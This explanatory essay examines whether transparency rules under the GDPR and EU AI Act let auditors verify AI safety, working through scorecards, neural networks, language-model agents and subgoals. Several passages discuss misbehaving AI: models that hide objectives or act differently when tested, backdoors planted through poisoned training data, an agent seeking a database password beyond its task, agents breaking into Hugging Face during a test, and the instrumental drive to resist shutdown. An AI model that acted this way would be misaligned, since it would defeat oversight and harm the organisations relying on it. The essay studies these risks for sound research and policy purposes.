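# Transparency requirements for AI decision-making and whether they make safety verification possible

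## The argument from transparency to safety verification

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that information about how a system reaches its decisions is available to a specified party, such as a customer, a regulator, an outside auditor or the general public. This information can range from a notice that software made the decision to a copy of the software itself. Several jurisdictions now require developers to provide some of this information.

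Much of the pressure for transparency comes from a technical fact. Developers do not write modern AI systems rule by rule. They train them on examples, and the product of the training is hard to read even for the people who ran it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of current models as poorly understood. A regulator who cannot see why a system decides as it does seems badly placed to say whether it is safe, and the natural remedy is to make the developer show how it works. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, took roughly this view. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a longer report on AI accountability, predicts that regulators of all types will find it easier to enforce the law if more information about AI systems reaches them. (The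 same sentence asks for better evaluations of the systems, so the agency was not relying on disclosure alone.)

Transparency may make enforcement easier, but the stronger belief is that an auditor who can see how a system decides can verify that it is safe. An auditor here is any person or body that examines the system against stated claims, other than the team that built it.

### What people want transparency for

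*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight uses of transparency. Two mainly benefit the company, which can use an explanation to soothe customers or steer them towards a purchase. Of the rest, four matter most for regulation: contesting a decision, using a system properly, assigning responsibility and verifying safety.

A person refused a bank loan needs the reasons for that decision in a form that lets her check them and object. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in public bodies, explicitly links explanations to complaints procedures, which let people act on the information an explanation gives them. A doctor using a diagnostic system needs a sense of what it does well and badly, so that she can predict how it will behave in unfamiliar cases. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator needs stored data and a record of the steps that led to the crash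 to determine who is liable. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road needs grounds for a claim about how it will behave on future journeys.

Information that serves one person can be useless to another. Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a household robot may do better with an explanation its owner will accept than with the true one, whereas an investigator or compliance officer needs the true reason. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), builders of systems that combine several language models wanted to trace how the software arrived at an answer and which data it used, partly so that someone could audit the system.

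Current transparency practices seem to suit builders best. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers, and asked how well these practices reflect their needs. Of the builders, 53% answered "very well", compared with 49% of the policymakers and only 28% of the users. The researchers recruited the policymakers largely through their own contacts, so the policymaker figure is rough.

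Safety verification is the most demanding use of transparency, because the auditor has to reach a conclusion about cases that nobody has seen.

### Four premises

Verification, a term from engineering, means establishing, to a stated standard of evidence, that a specific safety claim about a system is true. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes specifying how a system should behave, validating that this behaviour is desirable, and verifying that the system meets the specification. An auditor therefore cannot verify that a system is "safe" without saying what that means, but can try to verify a specific claim, such as that a loan system ignores the applicant's sex or that a coding assistant never deletes files outside its own folder.

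With that in place, the argument from transparency to verification has four premises:

1. Disclosure: a rule can oblige the developer to hand over an account of how the system decides.
2. Faithfulness: the account states what actually drives the system's behaviour.
3. Detection: a competent auditor who studies the account can recognise a risk from it.
4. Coverage: if the auditor finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system is safe.

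If all four premises hold, a transparency rule makes verification possible. The argument depends most on coverage. Without it, disclosure, faithfulness and detection support only the conclusion that auditors will catch some faults, which is useful but falls short of verification.

An auditor needs only one instance of a risk to find it, but to verify that the risk is absent, she needs grounds for thinking that no instance will occur under any conditions in which people will use the system, including those nobody tested.

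Even if the argument fails, it might still be possible to verify safety in another way. Weller points out that society relies on safety tests for aircraft autopilots. If a self-driving car passes comparable tests and accidents prove extremely rare, he thinks it may make sense to go ahead without fully understanding how the car makes decisions. On this view, transparency is a means to safety, and effort put into it could sometimes do more good elsewhere.

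### A credit scorecard

The premises look strongest for a very simple system, such as a scorecard. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines the general type as a set of criteria that each add points to a total, which the user compares with a threshold. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) includes a complete scorecard for an experiment on loan decisions, with points taken from a statistical model of 1,000 German credit records. The imaginary bank accepts applications that score more than 210. The applicant below wants to borrow €1,500 over 26 months.

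| Criterion | The applicant | Points | Possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the loan | €1,500 | 43 | 37 to 52 |
| Duration | 26 months | 9 | 0 to 37 |
| Instalment as a share of disposable income | 4% | 36 | 36 to 39 |
| Time in employment | 5 years | 42 | 31 to 42 |
| Property | Car | 38 | 37 to 48 |
| Earlier loans from the same bank | One | 33 | 33 or 37 |
| Total | | 201 | More than 210 needed |

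The bank refuses the applicant. It can easily disclose its entire decision process, which fits on a page. Making the explanation faithful takes almost no extra work, because the bank's computer only looks up these points and adds them. An auditor still has to check that the bank really uses this table, and can do so by recomputing a batch of past decisions. The auditor can also run a counterfactual test by changing one input and checking whether the outcome changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if the loan lasted between 6 and 12 months, it would earn 19 points for duration instead of 9, the total would rise to 211, and the bank should accept.

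Problems in the table can mostly be found by reading it. John-Mathews made a second version with a row for sex, which gives men 39 points and women 37, and anyone can see what is wrong with it without special tools. The version above has two oddities that an auditor would want to ask about. An applicant without work gets 37 points for employment, while one in the first year of a job gets 31. The row for earlier loans has entries for "more than two" and "at most one", so an applicant with exactly two has no score.

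However, not everyone reacts to a visible fault. John-Mathews showed each version of the table to 100 members of the public and asked them to imagine that they were the refused applicant. Of those whose table included the row for sex, 51% made critical comments, compared with 35% of the others, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how fair they rated the decision or how much they trusted it. These were lay readers who had not been told to look for discrimination, so the result provides little evidence about professional auditors, but it does explain why the detection premise needs the word "competent".

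Coverage holds because the auditor can check every possible case, which is unusual. The table sorts applicants into 6 bands of loan amount, 7 of duration, 4 of instalment, 5 of employment, 4 of property and 2 of earlier loans, which makes 6,720 possible combinations. A laptop can list the decisions for all of them in a moment. Often she does not need the list, because each row adds its points independently of the others. If the table has no row for sex, for example, sex does not enter any applicant's score.

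From the table alone, the auditor can verify that the bank does not use sex as a criterion, but not whether it refuses women more often. As John-Mathews notes, other criteria, such as length of employment, can stand in for sex if women and men differ on them. The auditor therefore also needs data on the applicants to compare refusal rates.

Real scorecards are larger but work in the same way. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built one with 16 variables from 10,459 records of home-equity credit lines. They note that auditors already know how to interpret such models, and that a lender can read the reasons for a refusal off the score. The more complex models they tested predicted defaults only slightly better, but they expect the gap to widen as lenders use richer data. Nobody has a scorecard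 that works for recognising images or writing text.

### A neural-network classifier

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. These connection strengths are the network's weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. The activations are the numbers the neurons produce, and they change with each input. A classifier is a network whose output is a category, such as "accept" or "refuse".

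John-Mathews also trained a small network for the loan decision, with two layers of ten neurons each. If such a network takes six numbers and outputs one, it has 60 + 100 + 10 = 170 connection weights, while large models have many billions. No single weight corresponds to a row in the table. Each neuron usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum of its weighted inputs, so the effect of the loan's duration depends on the amount, the applicant's job and everything else in the application.

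A developer can disclose a file of weights as easily as a one-page points system, but explaining the model's decisions is harder. The weights are an accurate record of the decision process because they determine the output for any given input. However, Sheh and Monteath observe that a printout of weights and activations is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for any but the most trivial problems. Developers therefore use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. One common kind, which includes Shapley values from game theory, assigns each input feature a share of the credit or blame for the output. Another finds a change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

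Post-hoc explanations are readable, but they may not be faithful. Sheh and Monteath warn that such an explanation can fit the decisions someone has examined but be wrong about others, and that in general only further probing reveals where. They also warn that the user may be unable to tell it apart from an account of the real process. The auditor of a classifier must therefore choose between a complete account that she cannot read, which puts detection in doubt, and a readable one that may not give the real cause, which puts faithfulness in doubt.

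An accurate explanation can leave out a fault in the system. In John-Mathews's experiment, some participants read that the network would have accepted a loan of less than 12 months. They got the same text whether or not the network used the applicant's sex, because the explanation method covered only things an applicant could change. Among these participants, 38% of those who faced the discriminating network made critical comments, compared with 39% of those who faced the non-discriminating one.

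An audit of a network also covers a much smaller share of the possible inputs. The scorecard's auditor could list all 6,720 cases. An image of only 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2 to the power of 784 possible versions, a number with 237 digits, so any audit can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Unlike a row of points in the scorecard, a network's behaviour on one input does not determine its behaviour on similar inputs.

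### A language-model agent

A language model is a large neural network trained to continue text. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model itself only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model works from next. The transcript is the record of one run, with the agent's actions, the tools' outputs and, where the developer includes it, the chain of thought.

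Suppose a company tells an agent to find out why its website is slow. The agent reads the server's logs, finds signs of trouble in the database, and then searches the company's files for the database password. Getting the password is a subgoal, which the agent pursues because it serves another goal. This may be harmless or a serious breach, and no developer wrote a rule that produced it.

For agents, it is not even clear what disclosure would cover. It could be the weights, the training data, the transcripts or something else. Developers also keep much of this to themselves. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index of 100 transparency indicators on which companies' average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

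A law might require developers to publish a model's weights, training data and training code, as the developers of a few language models already do. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) finds that even these models can't be checked in the ways that make open-source software trustworthy, though people often expect them to be. Software reviewers can read the code to work out how a program will behave, and they can rebuild the program to confirm that it matches the code. A model's weights have no clear link to its behaviour that a person could follow. Its training data is too vast to inspect in depth, though a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). Because training the same model twice gives different weights, an outsider cannot readily confirm that the published weights came from the published data. With present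 tools, users still have to trust the developer to a significant degree.

Others are more hopeful about openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls transparency "a governance mechanism in its own right", arguing that outsiders can inspect public weights and find vulnerabilities that a closed release would conceal. I see no contradiction between the two works.

 The hopeful claim is about finding faults, and Zingg and colleagues' doubts are about establishing that none remain.

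Unlike an image classifier, an agent produces a readable record as it works. If the logging software is sound, the transcript reliably shows which tool calls the agent made. The chain of thought, unlike a post-hoc explanation, comes from the same model that chooses the actions, but nothing guarantees that the reasons in the text are the ones that produced the next action. Faithfulness is therefore an open question for agents, and detection depends on whether an auditor can find the one step that matters, such as the search for the password, in a very long record.

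Coverage is weakest of all, because an agent's inputs include whatever it meets on the web or in a company's files, and its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their case on this possibility in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Their main concern is the hidden objective, an aim or tendency that a model acts on but does not admit when asked. A model that conceals such an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had one, so an auditor cannot tell from a clean record which of the two she has.

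Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has some capability, or to put bounds on its bias. To verify the absence of deception or hidden objectives, they also want evidence from inside the model, but they concede that the methods for getting it are not yet mature enough. The core argument of their position paper is a point of logic, so how much it should worry an auditor depends on how often real models behave differently under test than in use.

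## What the law requires developers to disclose

Several laws are meant to make developers disclose how their systems make decisions, and the most detailed come from the European Union (EU). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, controls what organisations may do with personal data, including when software makes decisions about people. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. Many of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, meaning those that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights if they failed. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

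What a developer must disclose depends heavily on who is asking. The table lists the main EU provisions. Those from the AI Act are taken from the European Commission's online edition as it stood on 27 July 2026.

| Provision | Who gets the information | What they can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | An explanation of a fully automated decision | May 2018 |
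| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Logs and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents, data sets and sometimes source code | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | Documents and access to general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |

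The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers fast-tracked the change to beat that deadline, and it came into force six days before it. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act and on 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU product-safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

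### Explanations for affected people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

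Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) still describes that label as not quite accurate. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had already accepted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

The case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency later sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her indicated very good credit, and the Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that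 the agency had explained something other than the calculation behind the refusal.

That court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed CK's own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers earn the same value. This is roughly a scorecard like the bank's, with CK's points filled in. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that the scorecard was the real one.

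The Court of Justice held more narrowly that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. For a credit profile, the Court thought it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which a counterfactual test shows.

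The words "actually applied" mean that the law requires a faithful explanation. If the real profile differed from the one CK received, the agency has to explain the difference. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to establish that it is accurate. The Court's answer includes no such requirement, so CK may not be entitled to the means of checking the explanation.

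Data protection authorities and courts can see more than the person affected by a decision. If a company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work, so they could compare the explanation with the real calculation.

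A true explanation of a decision can still mislead the person who receives it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that tells a 32-year-old she would get a loan if her account balance rose from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years, but if the bank uses a complex model, the advice may no longer hold once she is 34.

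Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right, against the deployer, the organisation using the system. It covers significant decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, so it can apply even if a human takes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect is likely to be limited because the new right covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR.

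It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. It formally applies already, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today might well be told that no system counts as high-risk yet.

These rights support the disclosure premise and, as written, the faithfulness premise. They do little for detection and nothing for coverage, because each explanation concerns one decision about one person, who usually has no training in auditing and cannot see how the system treated anyone else. If a lender's system refused women more often than equally reliable men, a woman could receive an accurate explanation of her own refusal and never learn about the disparity.

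### Information for organisations that use AI

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the system's performance on particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data.

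Most of this is about how well the system works, which may be all the hospital needs. If the instructions warn that the software misses more tumours in scans from older machines, a radiologist can take extra care with those scans without knowing the cause.

Article 13 requires less disclosure about why the system produces a given output. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. A developer whose system has an explanation feature must therefore describe it. Whether a system without one can still be "sufficiently transparent" is open to interpretation.

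Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. A record of an agent's tool calls would presumably qualify. The general requirement covers relevant events but does not mention the system's reasons for what it did.

Article 13 mainly serves disclosure. It also helps a little with coverage, because a deployer who knows the conditions under which the developer tested the system can avoid using it outside them. However, the developer can only warn of limits it knows about or could foresee. The logs help with detection, especially when an investigator is working out what went wrong.

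### Inspection by authorities

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules. For a bank's loan system, this will normally be the country's financial supervisor. Article 74 gives these authorities full access to the developer's documentation and to the data it used to train and test a high-risk system, as far as their work requires it.

The authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so this power has little practical use for now.

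A scorecard's source code would contain the entire decision process, but a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which Article 74 does not mention. An authority could argue that the weights fall under "source code", or rely on its general powers over products, which the article leaves intact. But the European Commission's rules for general-purpose models list weights and source code separately, which counts against treating weights as source code.

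The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly. The AI Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

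*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before these powers took effect, sets out the details. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do, which presumably makes it harder for the developer to learn what they are looking for.

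The regulation also requires the Commission to consider, before appointing an expert, whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

It is hard to see what more disclosure a law could require. This access also helps an evaluator check whether an explanation is faithful, because she can change the model's internal state and test the explanation instead of taking the developer's word for it. She may still not understand what she finds. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies of the same mechanism in a neural network that reached contradictory conclusions, until a third study showed that each was partly right.

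The fines have a similar limitation, because they discourage a developer from lying but cannot make it report what it doesn't know. Hadfield gives the example of a model that someone has trained further on insecure computer code. The model learns to write insecure code, as expected, but it may also advise a user who is unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. She writes that nobody knows why. No penalty, therefore, could have made the developer disclose the reason.

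Under its rules, the Commission closes a case if it finds no grounds for a fine, but it can reopen the case if the information turns out to have been incomplete or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The rules therefore don't treat a closed investigation as proof of safety either, which seems sensible. This also means that even the strongest inspection power in the AI Act leaves the coverage premise unproven.

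### Duties of frontier developers

Hadfield argues that most of what governments know about the most capable AI models is what the companies that build them, called frontier developers, have chosen to disclose. She contrasts this with cars and medical devices, which researchers can buy, take apart and test. Many earlier technologies were also patented, which required their inventors to publish how they worked. Developers of advanced AI models rely on trade secrets and confidentiality agreements instead.

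Her remedy, which she first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, is a national register of frontier models. Developers would have to tell the government how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, how many weights the model has, what tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. They would not have to pass a test or meet a standard, and the information would stay confidential. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration.

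Hadfield presents the register as groundwork for later regulation, arguing that "you can't regulate what you can't see". In terms of the four premises, the register is purely a disclosure measure.

Existing rules for frontier developers also rely mostly on the developer's own account. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord of September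 2026 is voluntary, so it gives regulators no legal right to any information.

A regulator who reads these documents learns which risks a company considers serious and how it tests for them. This can expose carelessness, such as a company's failure to test its model for a danger that its competitors take seriously. The documents reveal much less about how the model reaches a decision, so the disclosure these rules provide is narrower than the premise requires. The rules leave faithfulness and detection largely to the company's own testing.

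### Whether any of this covers an agent's subgoals

None of the GDPR or AI Act provisions above requires a developer to disclose how an agent chooses its subgoals. For example, they don't require the developer to explain why the agent investigating a slow website looked for a database password. The state laws are about how companies manage risk.

The GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply, because the agent made no decision about a person. Articles 12, 13 and 86 of the AI Act cover only high-risk systems, and a website maintenance tool is unlikely to be one. The company that owns the website therefore has no right under these provisions to learn why the agent sought the password. The Commission could investigate the underlying model, and employee-level access should let it study how the model behaves in such situations. But it could do so only to check the developer's compliance or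 to investigate a systemic risk, and one company's concern about a password would hardly be enough to justify that.

The result might be different for an agent that handles loan applications. Suppose the agent decides to confirm where an applicant works, searches her social media accounts for her employer, finds nothing and refuses the loan. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the bank must explain the procedure it actually applied to her personal data clearly enough that she can tell which data it used. The bank would find it difficult to do that honestly without mentioning that the agent was trying to confirm her employer. It would not have to give her the full transcript, because the Court does not accept a list of every step as an explanation.

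Courts are not required to read the GDPR this way, and the duty would arise only after the agent had made its decision, so it would not help a regulator learn in advance which subgoals an agent might pursue.

### How much transparency is enough

Article 13 sets out what transparency should achieve but lets developers choose the method. Deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, and the "type and degree" of transparency must be "appropriate".

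There is a good case for such flexible wording, because the AI Act covers everything from simple statistical models to large neural networks, including systems not yet invented. A rule requiring Shapley values, for example, would be unnecessary for a scorecard and of little use for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the Act as a form of "regulatory learning", in which standards, guidance and experience gradually make the requirements more precise.

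However, Buscemi and colleagues report that, in the meantime, organisations often struggle to turn the Act's obligations into specific checks, and countries are not equally prepared. When they wrote, European standards bodies were still working on technical standards. A developer that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act.

To help fill the gap, they sort the Act's demands on high-risk systems into 11 broad requirements, break each into smaller parts and attach checks to them. Some checks are controls, which examine an organisation's procedures and safeguards, and others are tests of the system's behaviour. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that tamper-evident logs exist, while five of the seven for robustness and safety are tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The researchers do not claim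 their list is definitive, and they expect others to break the requirements down differently.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers attach a card to each explanation, telling the reader what she can and cannot conclude from it. In the loan example, the card could warn the applicant that the advice may no longer apply if her job or number of dependents changes. Günther and colleagues think such cards might help developers meet some of the Act's transparency requirements, but Article 13 does not require them.

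Article 13's flexible wording is probably the better choice for legislators, since a precise rule written in 2024 could easily have fitted the wrong technology. But it is a serious problem for auditors, who need a specific claim to verify, and "sufficiently transparent" is too vague. One auditor might accept a neural network whose developer provides accuracy figures and a list of known weaknesses, while another might insist on an explanation of each output. Both could defend their decisions under Article 13 until a standard or a court settles the matter.

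## Subgoals and what disclosing their choice would involve

The GDPR and the AI Act do not require developers to disclose how an agent chooses its subgoals, so they do not define what such a disclosure would contain. A legislator writing this rule would first have to define "subgoal".

### What counts as a subgoal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it helps achieve another goal. People disagree about whether language models have goals of their own, but auditors can treat the task an agent receives as its final goal.

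When an agent investigating a slow website searches for the database password, getting into the database is a subgoal. Opening a particular settings file is only a step in its plan, and the agent would swap that step for another if the password turned up elsewhere. If the search also copies the password into a log the whole company can read, that is a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test that separates subgoals from side effects. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If the agent could get into the database without a search, it could skip the search and do just as well, so access was a subgoal. If the password were going to end up in the log anyway, the agent would still have to search for it, so the leak was a side effect.

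Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if something else were about to destroy the car. The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot buys beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off, all to fetch coffee, it intends each of these things. AI safety researchers usually call such means instrumental goals.

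Bob's fire also shows why a list of subgoals would not be enough for an auditor. An accurate list would include the insurance money but not Alice's car.

### How a harmless task can lead to a harmful subgoal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with harmless goals may still do harm. He expected any sufficiently advanced system to have "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Examples include protecting itself and acquiring resources.

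Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, such as staying in operation or having more resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In Bostrom's example, even an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips can use more resources to keep checking that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless something else is worth more to it.

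Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that certain means would help with many goals with the claim that agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that language models seem to understand such limits. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

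Thorstad is right that the second claim does not follow from the first. But he is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will take power from humanity. Most auditors have a smaller worry, that one agent will take a harmful shortcut in one company. That only requires the agent to lack the relevant scruple or fail to apply it once. The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence against this, because a model that rejects a shocking plan in conversation may still take a less obvious shortcut halfway through a task. Agents have already chosen harmful means, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

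The general theory is also of limited use in predicting what a particular agent will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that agents have reason to seek power, but points out that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. Bostrom concedes that the specific actions are not predictable. An auditor therefore has to examine how the particular agent makes its choices, and the form its subgoals take determines how easy that is.

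### Subgoals that the software states

A classical planner is a program that searches over operators, which are programmer-written descriptions of actions. Each operator has preconditions and effects. For example, "copy the data" might require free space on the new server and result in the data being there. If the goal is to have the data on the new server, a planner that works backwards from the goal selects the copy operator. If the server lacks space, the planner makes free space its subgoal and searches for an operator that produces it.

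Disclosure is about as easy here as for the bank's scorecard. The program can log every subgoal, every operator it tried and the rule it used to choose. But the program cannot take into account what the programmers left out. If the only effect listed for "delete old files" is free space, the planner treats deletion as harmless.

Other systems have two levels. In state *s*, the upper level picks a subgoal *g* with probability π_high(*g* | *s*). Given *s* and *g*, the lower level then picks an action *a* with probability π_low(*a* | *s*, *g*). The auditor can run a counterfactual test by holding *s* fixed, changing *g* and checking whether the actions change. If they stay the same whatever the subgoal, *g* does not explain them.

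The test is most useful if *g* is readable, as it is in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), where a planner gives subgoals to a separate actor. One experiment used 300 positions from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A language model wrote a subgoal for each position, and the researchers identified the impossible ones by searching the game. An auditor could check stated subgoals this way, at least in a world small enough to search. If the system learned its own subgoals during training, *g* may be a string of numbers that she can't interpret.

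### Plans inside neural networks

Many networks have no separate planning component, but some learn to plan anyway. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one such network, which plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board. Its designers had not given it a planner or a model of how the game works. Planning matters in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

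The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed these moves. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

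To find out whether the network acted on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and point the network towards the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random alterations. When the routes were for a box it had to push, it did so in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

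In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar network and found the plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them store future moves. When the researchers erased what these 59 had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. They also traced part of how the network makes its choice. Routes grow outwards from the boxes and back from the targets, a route that hits an obstacle shrinks again, and the stronger of two conflicting routes suppresses the weaker.

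This is about as much as an auditor could ask for, because it shows the options as well as the one chosen. But Sokoban is an unusually favourable case, because the researchers knew beforehand that a plan would consist of squares and directions. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

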